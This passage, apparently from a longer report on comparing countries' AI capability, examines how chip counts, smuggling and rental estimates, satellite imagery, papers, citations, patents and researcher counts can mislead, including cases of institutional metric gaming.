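The choice moves Britain from having no frontier model to leading the world, while the American lead changes by 2 points, less than the margin of error on the scores. The backward-looking Chinese lag doesn't change, because OpenAI's o3 had already passed Qwen3-Max's level in April 2025. Britain's rank depends almost entirely on one company, whereas a large country with several frontier developers can lose one to reclassification and keep nearly the same standing.

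Counting Gemini for both Britain and the United States is fair when measuring where people know how to build such models, since DeepMind has researchers in London and California. But it overstates what Britain could do without American cooperation, because Google owns the weights and decides where to train and run the model. A British government that fell out with Washington could not rely on having Gemini.

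## Counting chips and data centers

Analysts count a country's AI chips to judge what it could build or run next. No government publishes a full count, so analysts estimate the total from sales reports, customs records, satellite images and lists of known data centers. Their estimates of China's share of the world's AI computing power range from about 5 to 15 percent, and much of that spread comes from disagreement over which chips count as Chinese.

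### H100-equivalents

AI chips differ greatly in speed, so analysts convert them to a common unit. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip at its rated speed. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners explorer* uses this conversion:

H100-equivalents = number of chips × (chip's peak speed ÷ H100's peak speed)

Speed here means operations per second on 8-bit numbers, a low-precision format that AI models tolerate well. If a chip can't work with 8-bit numbers, Epoch AI uses its 16-bit speed. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

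The conversion matters a great deal for China, which has many slow chips. These are some of the counts in *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an analysis by ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy.

| Chip | Number acquired by China | H100-equivalents per chip | Total H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 1,495,000 | 0.15 | 224,000 |
| Nvidia A100 | 198,000 | 0.32 | 62,000 |
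| Huawei Ascend 910B | 600,000 | 0.34 | 202,000 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 650,000 | 0.77 | 499,000 |

China has more than twice as many H20s as 910Cs, but they supply less than half as much rated computing power.

That comparison understates the H20 for some work. Nvidia designed the chip to comply with American export rules, which limited its arithmetic but not its memory. A model answering users often has to wait for data from memory, so ChinaTalk considers the H20 arguably better than the H100 at this job. If each H20 counted as one H100, China's total would rise by almost 1.3 million.

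Measuring memory instead of computing power can also make China look weaker. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei will produce roughly a 25th as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Epoch AI puts the gap in usable high-bandwidth memory, the fast kind that AI chips need, at 73 to one.

The links between chips matter too, because large models run on many chips at once. Epoch AI's *AI chips* describes an index that accounts for memory and these links. By that index, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its rated computing power grew 2.6-fold.

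Software and idle time create a further gap between what a chip could do and what it does:

useful work = rated speed × share of that speed achieved × share of time in use

Suppose two countries each have a million H100-equivalents. One achieves 40 percent of the rated speed and keeps its chips busy 80 percent of the time, while the other manages 25 percent and 50 percent. The first gets about 2.6 times as much work from the same rated capacity. The software for Chinese chips is buggy, unstable and poorly documented, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, so rated speed probably overstates how much work Huawei's chips do.

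### Where the numbers come from

The most reliable starting point is the sellers' accounts. Nvidia reports its revenue from AI chips every quarter. Epoch AI combines that revenue with estimated prices and Nvidia's statements about which chips it was shipping to estimate how many chips Nvidia has sold. It checks the estimate against Nvidia's disclosure that it had shipped 4 million Hopper chips (the generation that includes the H100) and 3 million newer Blackwell chips by October 2025. If each Hopper counts as one H100 and each Blackwell as 2.5, the disclosed shipments equal about 11.5 million H100-equivalents.

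Assigning the chips to owners takes more guesswork. Epoch AI uses company filings, press reports and industry analysts' work, and runs simulations that draw a random value for each uncertain quantity. Sellers record a sale when they deliver to their immediate customer, which may be a company that assembles servers, so a chip can enter the count months before anyone switches it on. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimated that five American companies owned over 70 percent of the world's AI computing power, with Google alone owning about 25 percent. Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent at the end of 2025.

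Customs records show where chips go, regardless of who owns them. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports an October 2026 estimate, based on such records, that 72 percent of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China. Chips that China makes for its own use don't cross a border, so Epoch AI adds them using production data.

Raw trade statistics would give a much worse answer. World Trade Atlas' *AI compute supply chain* notes that customs codes cover all processors and computers and can't separate AI chips from ordinary PC parts. OEC's *AI Infrastructure Trade Flows* ranks Hong Kong first in the world for processor imports, but only because traders there re-export them.

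Lists of known data centers provide the most detail but the poorest coverage. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) gathered data on about 500 systems from company announcements, web searches and existing lists. Each system had at least 1 percent of the performance of the leading system when it began operating. In March 2025, the United States had about 75 percent of the total performance of the systems in the dataset, and China had 15 percent.

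The list covers only 10 to 20 percent of the world's capacity. Pilz and colleagues believe that the national shares are broadly representative, but that is true only if the list misses about the same proportion in every country. If it covered 15 percent of capacity in other countries and 30 percent in China, China's true share would be 8 percent. If it covered only 7.5 percent in China, the true share would be 26 percent.

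The list omits a lot of American hardware. Google, the world's largest owner of AI hardware, rarely publicizes where it uses its own chips, so the list covers them poorly. The Federal Reserve (2026), which used Epoch AI's data, warned that the Chinese figures are lower bounds. China's share can still be too high if the list misses a larger fraction of American hardware than of Chinese hardware.

The share also depends on which systems are counted. Visuals for Humans' *Compute Power by Geography* used only the systems with confirmed locations and performance, 482 of the 786 in a version of Epoch AI's list, and put China's share at 10.8 percent.

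### China's share under each definition

ChinaTalk counted China's computing power source by source, so its figures show how China's share grows as more sources are included. The table adds one source at a time and divides the running total by Epoch AI's estimate of the world total, 20 million H100-equivalents.

| Source added | H100-equivalents | Running total | Share of world |
|---|---|---|---|
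| Foreign chips bought legally | 463,000 | 463,000 | 2% |
| Huawei chips | 701,000 | 1,164,000 | 6% |
| Chips from smaller Chinese makers | 204,000 | 1,367,000 | 7% |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 1,819,000 | 9% |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 2,845,000 | 14% |

Epoch AI's ownership figure of just over 5 percent is close to the second row because it covers Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips that Chinese customers bought legally. Its customs-based figure of 10 percent is close to the fourth row, which covers all chips in China. These estimates mostly agree when they use the same definition. The 15 percent in the list of known systems matches the last row only by coincidence, since that list leaves out the foreign machines that Chinese companies rent.

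ChinaTalk gives a 90 percent range of 1.8 to 4.8 million for the total. The lower limit is the sum of the low ends for each source, and the upper limit is the sum of the high ends, so the total would reach either limit only if every source were at the same extreme at once. If the errors were independent, the range would be roughly 2.2 to 4.0 million, or 11 to 20 percent of the world total.

### Smuggled chips

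The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, so some buyers get them through intermediaries. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) uses Chinese government records and Southeast Asian trade data to trace restricted chips to China, including to universities.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimated the volume in two ways. One begins with public allegations about chips that left legitimate supply chains:

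smuggled chips = alleged chips × share of allegations that are true ÷ share of smuggling detected

By the end of 2025, prosecutors and journalists had alleged that chips equivalent to about 282,000 Nvidia H100s had been diverted or gone missing. Two cases make up nearly 90 percent of that total. American prosecutors accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of chips. Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, had imported at least 136,000 chips, but Nvidia found the equivalent of only 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites.

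If 80 percent of the allegations are true and investigators detect 80 percent of smuggling, the total is 282,000. If they detect only 10 percent, it is about 2.3 million. Nobody knows the detection rate, and Epoch AI based its central guess of 25 percent partly on research on tax evasion and corporate fraud. After further discounts for doubtful cases, this method gave a median of 530,000.

The other method multiplies the number of Chinese dealers by the number of chips each one sells, using what journalists learned from the dealers, and gave an estimate of 700,000. Epoch AI combined the two estimates into a median of 660,000, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Five of the cases appear in the evidence for both methods, so their agreement is weaker support than it would be if the evidence were separate.

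The median estimate of smuggling adds about 3 percentage points to China's 5 percent share by ownership. The top of the range adds 8, which would mean that most of the AI computing power inside China was smuggled in. ChinaTalk's estimate of chips smuggled in 2025 alone rose from 240,000 to 312,000 when the Supermicro case became public.

*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) later claimed that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips had ended up in China. OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents and 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. At the same ratio, 1.5 gigawatts would be about 1.4 million H100-equivalents, near the top of Epoch AI's range. However, the claim dates from December 2026, so it may include almost a year of smuggling that Epoch AI's estimate does not.

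Trade records also suggest that chips are smuggled into China. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*. Smuggling would explain the mismatch, because the exporter has to hide the destination. The importer has little reason to hide the shipment, since selling the chips is legal in China. At the prices in the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents.

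There are innocent explanations too. Importing countries usually record where goods were made, while exporting countries record the expected destination. A server made in Malaysia and sold to China through Singapore could therefore appear in China's figures for imports from Malaysia but not in Malaysia's figures for exports to China. Many servers also contain no AI chips.

Regulators could learn more if chips could provide proof of their location. In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Tavenner (2026) discusses such location checks, which American policymakers increasingly favor.

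### Rented chips and stored chips

When a Chinese company rents an American company's machines in Malaysia, the computing power can be counted as American, Malaysian or Chinese, depending on whether the count goes by owner, location or user. ChinaTalk estimated that Chinese companies rent about 1 million H100-equivalents abroad, with a plausible range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. It added up reports of individual projects, including a large cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that involves ByteDance and Oracle, and then raised the total to account for undiscovered projects. No public data can show how large that adjustment should be.

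ChinaTalk doubted that Chinese developers could use these machines for large training runs, because sending data over long distances causes delays. A reader objected that distance shouldn't prevent training. The objection is stronger, because the heavy traffic in a training run is between chips in the same data center. Chinese limits on sending user data abroad are probably a bigger obstacle, as the reader also noted.

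Governments can also take away rented capacity without moving any chips. In November 2026, the Commerce Department closed the loophole that had let Chinese developers rent American computing power in overseas data centers, according to Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*. Rhodium Group estimates that strict enforcement, combined with an end to smuggling and licensed sales of Nvidia's H200 chip, would give the United States 12 times as much computing power as Chinese firms can use in 2027, rather than 6 times. Smuggled and rented chips probably make up almost half of China's computing power, according to *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026). China's rank therefore depends heavily on how well Washington enforces its rules.

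Chips can also be held up between two countries. *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing had not yet let them into mainland China. Their combined computing power is more than half that of all the foreign and Huawei chips that ChinaTalk found China had acquired legally. A count by mainland imports would exclude these chips, but a count by sales may include them even though neither country could train a model on them while they were in storage.

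### Working backward from demand

ChinaTalk also published a second analyst's estimate of how many chips China's AI services need. He and the first analyst did not compare numbers until both had finished. His total was 2.8 million H100-equivalents, and he quoted the first analyst's chip count as 2.7 million.

He estimated that answering users and running other AI services would keep 237,000 H100-equivalents busy around the clock. Chips that serve users are idle part of the time, so he divided by 55 percent to get 431,000. He added 128,000 for training, which made about 558,000. He then assumed that only 20 percent of the chips China had bought were at work at any moment, which gave a total of 2.8 million (558,000 ÷ 0.20).

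The match with the chip count depends almost entirely on that 20 percent, which came from conversations and common estimates. The answer would be 5.6 million at 10 percent and 1.9 million at 30 percent.

The last step also seems to count some idle time twice. If 20 percent is the share of chips at work at a given moment, he should have divided the number at work by it, not a total that already includes idle chips. Spread over the whole year, his training estimate is equivalent to about 34,000 H100-equivalents in constant use. That brings the number at work to 271,000, and dividing by 20 percent gives 1.4 million, half the published total. The demand estimate is therefore weak support for the chip count.

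Official Chinese figures are difficult to use because the number of operations a chip can perform depends on their precision. A reader of ChinaTalk's article cited a government speech that put the country's AI computing power at 1,590,000 petaflops at the end of 2025 (a petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second). That total equals about 800,000 H100-equivalents if it refers to 8-bit operations and 1.6 million if it refers to 16-bit ones. An earlier government target of 300,000 petaflops for 2025 used 32-bit operations, according to *More than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025). Comparing these totals without checking the precision could produce an error larger than the whole estimate of smuggling.

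### What satellites can see at Horinger

Analysts can check some claims with satellite images. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates, mainly from such images, the capacity of Huawei's data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centers.

AI chips produce a lot of heat, so Cottier and Bye counted the cooling units on and around each building. They used the units' type and size to calculate how much heat the units could remove, and from that how much power the computers inside could use. One zone of the campus had so little cooling that it probably held no powerful AI chips, although its buildings looked almost identical to the others.

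Four buildings had dense cooling and appeared complete. Water vapor above a cooling tower and the blurred colors of moving fans suggested that three were running. Cottier and Bye then used Huawei's sales, allowing four months for installation, to judge which chips were inside. They estimated 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 36,000 to 141,000. The largest AI data center in the world, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has about 14 times as many.

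The range is wide because satellite images don't show the chips. For example, Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* assumes that companies have filled about 76 percent of the racks, the figure reported for the surrounding district. Comparing the two countries' largest sites also reveals little about their total computing power, because Horinger has less than 5 percent of what ChinaTalk found inside China.

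Electrical power is a poor measure of computing power here. Huawei's Horinger site has about 480 H100-equivalents for each megawatt its computers use, while OpenAI's fleet has about 920. Ranking by megawatts would therefore make Horinger look about twice as strong as it is relative to OpenAI's fleet.

### Announced projects

Horinger also shows how far plans can exceed installed capacity. One report suggests the campus could grow to 50 buildings, but Epoch AI has not confirmed this. At the average capacity of the three working buildings, 50 would hold about 1.35 million H100-equivalents, 17 times what was running in August 2026. Epoch AI projects 141,000 by early 2028.

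A widely shared 2025 ranking of countries by AI computing power was misleading because it drew on Epoch AI's list of AI clusters, which includes planned sites as well as working ones. The ranking, by the Texas hosting company TRG Datacenters, gave the United States about 40 million H100-equivalents, the United Arab Emirates 23 million and China only 400,000.

The Emirati figure can't be a count of working machines, because it exceeds the 20 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI estimated for the entire world. The American figure is twice that estimate. Adding up planned sites favors countries whose governments and companies announce huge projects early, as the Emirates did with a campus of several gigawatts. The Federal Reserve used the same source for a chart of planned clusters but left China out because there was too little information about Chinese projects. The 2025 table included China,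 so it compared the Emirates' planned sites with only the Chinese machines that outsiders had found.

A count of real chips is hard to inflate. At the prices in the Supermicro case, adding a million H100-equivalents would cost about $18 billion, and the sale would appear in the seller's accounts. In Hennessy and Goodhart's model, a cost this high should keep gaming low. But announcing a data center costs almost nothing and may attract investors.

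Companies can also benefit from understating how much computing power they have or use. A company with smuggled chips has an obvious reason to hide them, and a developer that reports a small training run looks more efficient. ChinaTalk's demand estimate raises DeepSeek's published training time by half to account for possible underreporting, though the size of the correction is a guess.

### How well computing power predicts model quality

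If computing power determined model quality, China should be much further behind than it is. Pilz and colleagues report that the computing power used to train notable models has grown 4.1-fold a year since 2010. If a follower has 1/*R* of the leader's computing power and nothing else matters, it should be behind by

ln *R* / ln 4.1 years

By this formula, Rhodium Group's figure of a sixfold American advantage gives a lag of 15 months, and Luong's figure of 33 for the ratio between the largest American and Chinese training runs gives 30 months. But the measured lag is about four to eight months. Applied in reverse to that lag, the formula implies that Chinese models perform as if their developers had 40 to 60 percent of the American computing power.

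This is partly because a country doesn't train one model with all its chips. OpenAI used about half its computing power in 2025 to serve users, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), and labs use much of the rest for experiments. A follower can skip many of those experiments by reading published research or training on the leader's outputs. American chips are also divided among several competing labs, each of which does its own research.

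Computing power does not predict model quality well among the leading American labs either. The table shows Epoch AI's estimate of each lab's computing power for December 2025, along with the score of one of the lab's leading 2025 models in Epoch's own tests on GPQA Diamond, the multiple-choice science benchmark.

| Lab | H100-equivalents in use (range) | Model | GPQA Diamond (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
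| OpenAI | 1.74 million (1.25–2.19) | GPT-5 | 84.5 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million (1.01–2.55) | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.8 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million (0.84–1.72) | Claude Opus 4.1 | 73.2 |
| Meta | 1.00 million (0.61–1.64) | Llama 4 Maverick | 67.0 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million (0.55–0.70) | Grok 4 | 87.0 |

The lab with the least computing power had the highest score, and computing power and score were almost uncorrelated (the rank correlation is about −0.1). Five labs and one test are too few to prove much, and the labs released these models months before the date of the chip estimates. But ranking countries by chips alone would be the same kind of mistake as ranking Meta's models above xAI's.

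All five labs in the table had more than half a million H100-equivalents. The table leaves out every company with only a few thousand chips, so it doesn't show that a developer can reach the frontier without a large supply. Above half a million, extra chips may affect how many people a lab can serve and how many experiments it can run more than how well its best model scores.

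## Counting papers, citations, patents and researchers

A country has to spend billions of dollars to get more AI chips, but getting more research papers costs far less. Some governments and universities have paid for each paper. Most of the evidence on how researchers respond to such rewards covers science as a whole, not just AI.

### Paying for papers

Around 1990 the physics department of Nanjing University began paying its researchers about $25 for each paper in a journal covered by Web of Science, an index that the data company Clarivate now owns. Nanjing led China's universities in such papers for seven years in a row, and other universities copied the policy. *Publish or impoverish* (Quan, Chen and Shu, 2017) covers 168 of these policies from 100 universities, with payments ranging from $30 to $165,000 per paper. The table gives the average payment at 40 of the universities.

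| Journal | 2008 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| *Nature* or *Science* | $26,212 | $43,783 |
| *PNAS* | $3,156 | $3,513 |
| *PLOS ONE* | $1,096 | $984 |
| *LIBRI*, a minor library-science journal | $650 | $484 |

A Chinese professor earned about $8,600 a year on average, so a paper in *Nature* or *Science* brought in about five years' salary. The true ratio was higher, because the salary figure is adjusted for China's lower prices and the payments aren't.

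Publishing many papers could also pay well. One professor at Heilongjiang University published 279 papers in a single crystallography journal and collected more than half of the rewards the university paid between 2004 and 2009. Leading universities responded by paying for prestige instead of volume. Zhejiang University raised its payment for a paper in *Nature* or *Science* from $6,000 in 2002 to $45,000 in 2015, and cut its payment for one in *PLOS ONE* from $900 to nothing. Lower-ranked universities kept paying for volume.

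China's papers in the index grew about 17-fold between 1995 and 2013, but its research spending grew more than 30-fold. Quan and colleagues did not test how much of the growth in papers the payments had caused. In February 2020 China's science and education ministries told universities to stop paying cash for individual papers and to rely less on paper counts in hiring and promotion. Output kept growing afterwards, so cash can't have been the only cause.

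From the early 1990s the Australian government distributed some research funds to universities according to how many papers each published, with little regard to quality. Linda Butler of the Australian National University reported in 2003 that Australia's share of papers in the main science index had grown by a quarter in a decade, while its citation impact had dropped from sixth among 11 rich countries in 1988 to tenth in 1993.

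Butler's study became a standard warning against funding by paper count, but her finding that Australia's impact fell is in doubt. In 2017 Peter van den Besselaar and two colleagues repeated the analysis with data covering a longer period and concluded that impact had risen along with output. The timing also weakens Butler's explanation, since a funding formula from the early 1990s can explain little of a fall that had already happened by 1993.

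### Italy's citations to itself

Italy tied careers to citations as well as papers. Under rules announced in 2011, a scientist who wanted a professorship had to pass at least two of three thresholds, which covered papers, citations and the h-index (the largest number *h* such that *h* of the person's papers have at least *h* citations each). The evaluation agency initially set each threshold at the median for people who already held the post. It counted self-citations, so candidates could improve their chances by citing themselves.

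Baccini, De Nicolao and Petrovich (2019), in *Citation gaming induced by bibliometric evaluation*, looked for the effect in national data. For Italy and ten other rich countries, they calculated

inwardness = citations a country's papers receive from the same country ÷ all citations they receive

Inwardness covers both self-citation and citation clubs, whose members agree to cite one another. Italy's inwardness rose from 20.6 percent in 2000 to 30.7 percent in 2016. Until 2008 it grew about as fast as in the other ten countries. From 2008 to 2016 it grew by 8.3 percentage points, compared with an average of 3.6 in the others, and Italy had the largest increase in 23 of 27 fields.

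International co-authorship also raises inwardness, because citations from either partner's country then count as domestic. But Italy collaborated less than its European neighbors, and its rate of collaboration did not rise suddenly. Baccini and colleagues could not rule out that Italian scientists had turned to narrower, more national topics, but scientists in nearly every field had no obvious reason to do so just as the rules changed.

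The effect on Italy's total was modest. Without the extra 4.7 points, 74.0 percent of its citations would have come from abroad instead of 69.3 percent. If added domestic citations account for the whole difference, they raised the total by about 7 percent (74.0 ÷ 69.3 = 1.07). An increase of that size could move a country past a close rival but not much further.

*The false myth of the rise in self-citations* (2019) disputed the whole account and credited the evaluations with improving the impact of Italian research. Its data came from a database of the world's top 100,000 scientists. This is weak evidence about ordinary candidates, because most scientists in that group would pass a threshold set at the median without inflating their citations, and counting self-citations can't reveal citation clubs.

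### Buying a researcher's address

The Shanghai ranking, one of the best-known university rankings, gives credit for each employee on Clarivate's annual list of highly cited researchers. The list names about 7,000 people who have written several papers among the most cited 1 percent in their fields. Adding one of these researchers can lift a low-ranked university by more than 100 places.

Many of these researchers list addresses at more than one university. A study of an earlier version of the list found that counting secondary addresses moved King Abdulaziz University in Saudi Arabia "from nowhere to second" in the world, according to Times Higher Education's *Secondary affiliations lift King Abdulaziz University in rankings*. Since 2014 the Shanghai ranking has counted only primary addresses.

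Researchers then switched their Saudi addresses from secondary to primary. *The affiliation game of Saudi Arabian higher education & research institutions* (Yoran and Sebastian, 2023) found that the number of highly cited researchers with a Saudi secondary address fell from 129 in 2014 to 10 in 2020, while the number with a Saudi primary address rose from 27 in 2014 to 109 in 2022. Of the 2022 group, 75 percent also had a foreign address, compared with at most 13 percent in the other countries in the study.

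The Spanish newspaper El País found that Saudi universities had paid many of these researchers to list a Saudi university as their first affiliation while keeping their existing jobs. The University of Córdoba suspended one of its chemists, Rafael Luque, without pay for 13 years over his Saudi affiliation. Not every case was improper, since some of the researchers may really have worked mainly in Saudi Arabia.

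After the scandal, the Saudi count fell to 76 in the 2023 list, and King Abdulaziz University's fell from 31 to 12. SIRIS Academic's *A turning point for Saudi Arabian affiliations* estimated that the university would lose more than 50 places in the Shanghai ranking. Of the previous year's Saudi names, 52 were no longer on the list, but it is unclear whether Clarivate excluded them, their citations fell short or they asked to leave.

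Clarivate introduced extra checks on researchers' addresses in 2024, which can include asking the universities concerned. It also excludes people for suspicious publishing or citation patterns. It excluded about 2,400 people in 2025, up from 2,000 in 2024, according to Times Higher Education's *‘Hyperprolific authors’ omitted from highly cited researcher list*. That is roughly one exclusion for every three people on the list, so the national totals now depend heavily on Clarivate's judgment.

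### Paper mills and a risk index

Paper mills are businesses that sell mass-produced papers, often fabricated, to people who need publications. In *The entities enabling scientific fraud at scale*, Richardson, Hong and colleagues looked for signs of cooperation between such businesses and journals. *PLOS ONE* names the editor who accepted each article, so they could search for editors whose accepted articles were retracted or publicly criticized far more often than chance would explain. They flagged 45 editors, 0.25 percent of the journal's total, who had handled 1.3 percent of its articles and 30.2 percent of those it later retracted.

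The researchers also gathered 32,786 papers suspected of coming from paper mills, using lists that experts had compiled. The number of these papers published each year was doubling every 1.5 years, while the number of all scientific papers doubles every 15 years. Some of the increase may reflect better detection, and Richardson and colleagues acknowledge that fraud could always have been widespread.

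Conferences have the same problem, and they matter more in AI than in most fields. The engineering association IEEE publishes the proceedings of many of them. Richardson and colleagues flagged 183 of 19,969 IEEE conferences since 2003 for an unusual number of "tortured phrases", odd synonyms produced by software used to disguise copied text, such as "counterfeit consciousness" for "artificial intelligence". At least seven conference series had this problem every year they met.

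Lokman Meho of the American University of Beirut designed the Research Integrity Risk Index to measure the risk for whole universities. It combines a university's retraction rate with the share of its papers in journals that the major indexes have since dropped. *Gaming the Metrics?* (2025) ranks seven Indian universities as the highest risk. The eighth, Taif University in Saudi Arabia, was in the top 500 of the 2024 Shanghai ranking.

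The paper's note on the table describes the score as the sum of two ranks, with a lower score meaning a higher risk. The scores in the table don't fit that description. Two universities that each have ranks adding up to 6 have different scores, 0.838 and 0.807, and the riskiest universities have the highest scores. The order of the universities may still be right, but an outsider would need the formula to check it.

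Critics also object that retractions reflect how hard people look for misconduct. Richardson and colleagues examined 2,213 papers that readers had reported for sharing images with other papers, and journals had retracted only 34 percent of them. A university that investigates its staff can therefore look worse than one that ignores complaints. Authors may also have chosen a journal in good faith before an index dropped it. If governments rewarded a low risk score, universities would have a reason to resist retractions.

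### Who leads in AI research

Stanford HAI counted about 258,000 AI papers in computer science in 2024, up from 102,000 in 2013. China leads the United States on some of HAI's measures and trails on others.

| Measure | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Share of AI papers, 2024 | 7.3% | 17.8% |
| Share of citations to AI papers, 2024 | 12.6% | 20.6% |
| Papers among the 100 most cited, 2024 | 46 | 41 |
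| Share of AI patents granted, 2024 | 12.1% | 74.2% |
| Share of citations from later patents, 2010–24 | 51.9% | 29.8% |

Europe had 11.1 percent of the papers and 19.5 percent of the citations. The ratio of citation share to paper share is about 1.8 for Europe, 1.7 for the United States and 1.2 for China, so Europe is level with the United States or slightly ahead in citations per paper.

Stanford HAI could not assign 39.3 percent of the papers to any country, because the database it used lacked the authors' institutions. This unassigned group is larger than any single country's. Among papers with a known country, China's share was about 29 percent and America's 12 percent. China would still lead unless far more of the unassigned papers were American than Chinese, but its exact share is very uncertain.

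Missing data can also create a false trend. The Next Web's (2026) summary of the findings gave China 23.2 percent of papers and 69.7 percent of patents, which appear to be the 2023 figures from the previous year's edition. The drop from 23.2 percent to the new figure of 17.8 percent probably reflects missing data rather than a slump in Chinese research. The American share also fell by 3 points, probably for the same reason, in the year that the unassigned share jumped.

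The list of the 100 most cited papers avoids much of this uncertainty but is sensitive to small changes. The American count fell from 64 in 2021 to 46 in 2024, while China's rose from 33 to 41. Hong Kong, which Stanford HAI lists separately, had 15. A joint paper counts once for each country involved, so some of those 15 are probably in the mainland's total too. If at least six are not, China and Hong Kong together had more papers on the list than the United States.

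### Home bias in citations

Researchers cite their compatriots more than the size of the country would lead one to expect. Qiu, Steinwender and Azoulay (2025), in *Paper tiger?*, measured this home bias with 202 million citations to articles from 2000 to 2021 in 461 leading English-language journals. For each country they calculated

home bias = share of its citations that come from home − its share of the world's papers

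If citations ignored borders, a country with 15 percent of the world's papers would supply about 15 percent of the citations to any country's work, including its own. China published 14.9 percent of the world's papers but supplied 57.2 percent of the citations to its own work, a home bias of 42.3 points. The United States published 21.2 percent and supplied 37.1 percent, a home bias of 15.9 points. China had the largest home bias in 18 of 20 fields, but its home bias in goods and services trade is among the lowest.

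Qiu and colleagues then reduced each country's home citations to the number expected without bias. This is the same as

corrected citations = all citations × (1 − home bias)

For China, that gives 16.9 million × 0.577 = 9.8 million, which moves it from second place to fourth, behind the United States, Britain and Germany. The American total falls from 81 million to about 68 million but is still far ahead.

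The correction is too harsh because it treats every unexpected home citation as worthless. Chinese engineers may cite each other because they work on the same problems. Still, there is some support for a discount. In countries with a strong home bias, home citations were less likely than foreign ones to come from papers on a related topic.

The ranking also covers two decades rather than just the present. China's share of computer science articles in these journals rose from 2.4 to 42.5 percent over that period, and its older papers have had the most time to collect citations. A corrected ranking based only on recent papers would probably place China higher than fourth.

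The study has no separate figures for AI. If each country's overall home bias also applied to AI, China's share of AI citations would fall from 20.6 to 11.9 percent and the American share from 12.6 to 10.6 percent. China's lead would shrink from 8 percentage points to just over 1. This is only an illustration, but it shows that home bias could account for most of the lead.

### Patents

China's 74 percent share of AI patents mostly reflects grants by its own patent office. Fewer than 10 percent of Chinese applications are also filed abroad, according to MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026). Filing abroad is expensive, so companies tend to do it for inventions they expect to sell there. Chinese local governments subsidized patent applications for years, much as universities paid for papers. In 2021, the national patent office ordered local governments to phase out the subsidies.

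Citations from later patents favor the United States, and 44 percent of Chinese AI patents had none, compared with 19 percent of American ones. This comparison is biased toward the United States because American law requires applicants to disclose relevant earlier inventions they know of, and inventors everywhere mostly cite patents from their own country. The citation total also goes back to 2010, when China had few AI patents. However, American filings in Stanford HAI's data often cite Chinese patents, while Chinese filings cite American ones far less, which favors China.

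Neither patent measure is a good guide to who builds the best models, because a patent has to describe the invention publicly and a developer may prefer to keep a training method secret.

### What the leading labs no longer publish

Companies produced 87 of the 95 notable AI models that Epoch AI identified in 2025, and universities produced one. But companies wrote only 6 of the 100 most cited AI papers of 2024, down from 19 of the top 100 of 2022, not counting joint work with universities.

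Much of the change is deliberate. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, training data and training method. In 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind was holding back some papers on generative AI for six months. Developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without their training code. Several Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, still publish detailed accounts of how they train their models, so published research covers more of China's frontier work than of America's.

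This secrecy hardly affects the paper count. If the American labs published another thousand papers a year, they would add only 0.4 percent to the world total. Secrecy could matter much more for the list of the 100 most cited papers, where a few famous ones would change the countries' ranking.

### Conference papers

Analysts who want to leave out weak papers often count only those at leading conferences, where reviewers reject most submissions. The largest is NeurIPS, which received more than 21,000 submissions in 2025 and accepted about a quarter.

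Reviewers at that scale are inconsistent. In a 2021 experiment, NeurIPS had two separate committees judge the same 882 papers, and about half of those that one committee accepted were rejects for the other. Random errors largely cancel out in a count of thousands of papers, but they also reward persistence. If a borderline paper has a 25 percent chance at each conference, its chance of getting into at least one of three is

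1 − 0.75³ = 58 percent

A country whose researchers submit more papers, and resubmit them more often, will therefore have more accepted even if its work is no better.

Some authors also cheat. In 2021 the computer scientist Michael Littman described rings of researchers who secretly told each other which papers were theirs, arranged to review them and gave them high scores. Nobody knows how common these rings are. They would distort a comparison between countries only if they were more common in one than in another, and there is no good evidence on that either.

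### Counting researchers

A count of researchers is harder to inflate than a count of papers, because each person counts once however many papers they write. The result depends on whether researchers are counted under their country of origin, training or work. Someone with a first degree from Beijing, a doctorate from Stanford and a job at OpenAI counts as Chinese by origin but American by training or work.

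MacroPolo, a think tank at the Paulson Institute in Chicago, applied two of these rules to NeurIPS authors, using where they earned their first degree as a sign of origin.

| Rule | US, 2019 | US, 2022 | China, 2019 | China, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country of first degree | 20% | 18% | 29% | 47% |
| Country of work | 59% | 42% | 11% | 28% |

China was far ahead in 2022 when researchers are counted by origin, which indicates how many able people a country's schools and universities produce. The United States was far ahead when they are counted by workplace, which indicates where those people work now. The gap between the two counts also measures American dependence on immigrants, which a single ranking would not show.

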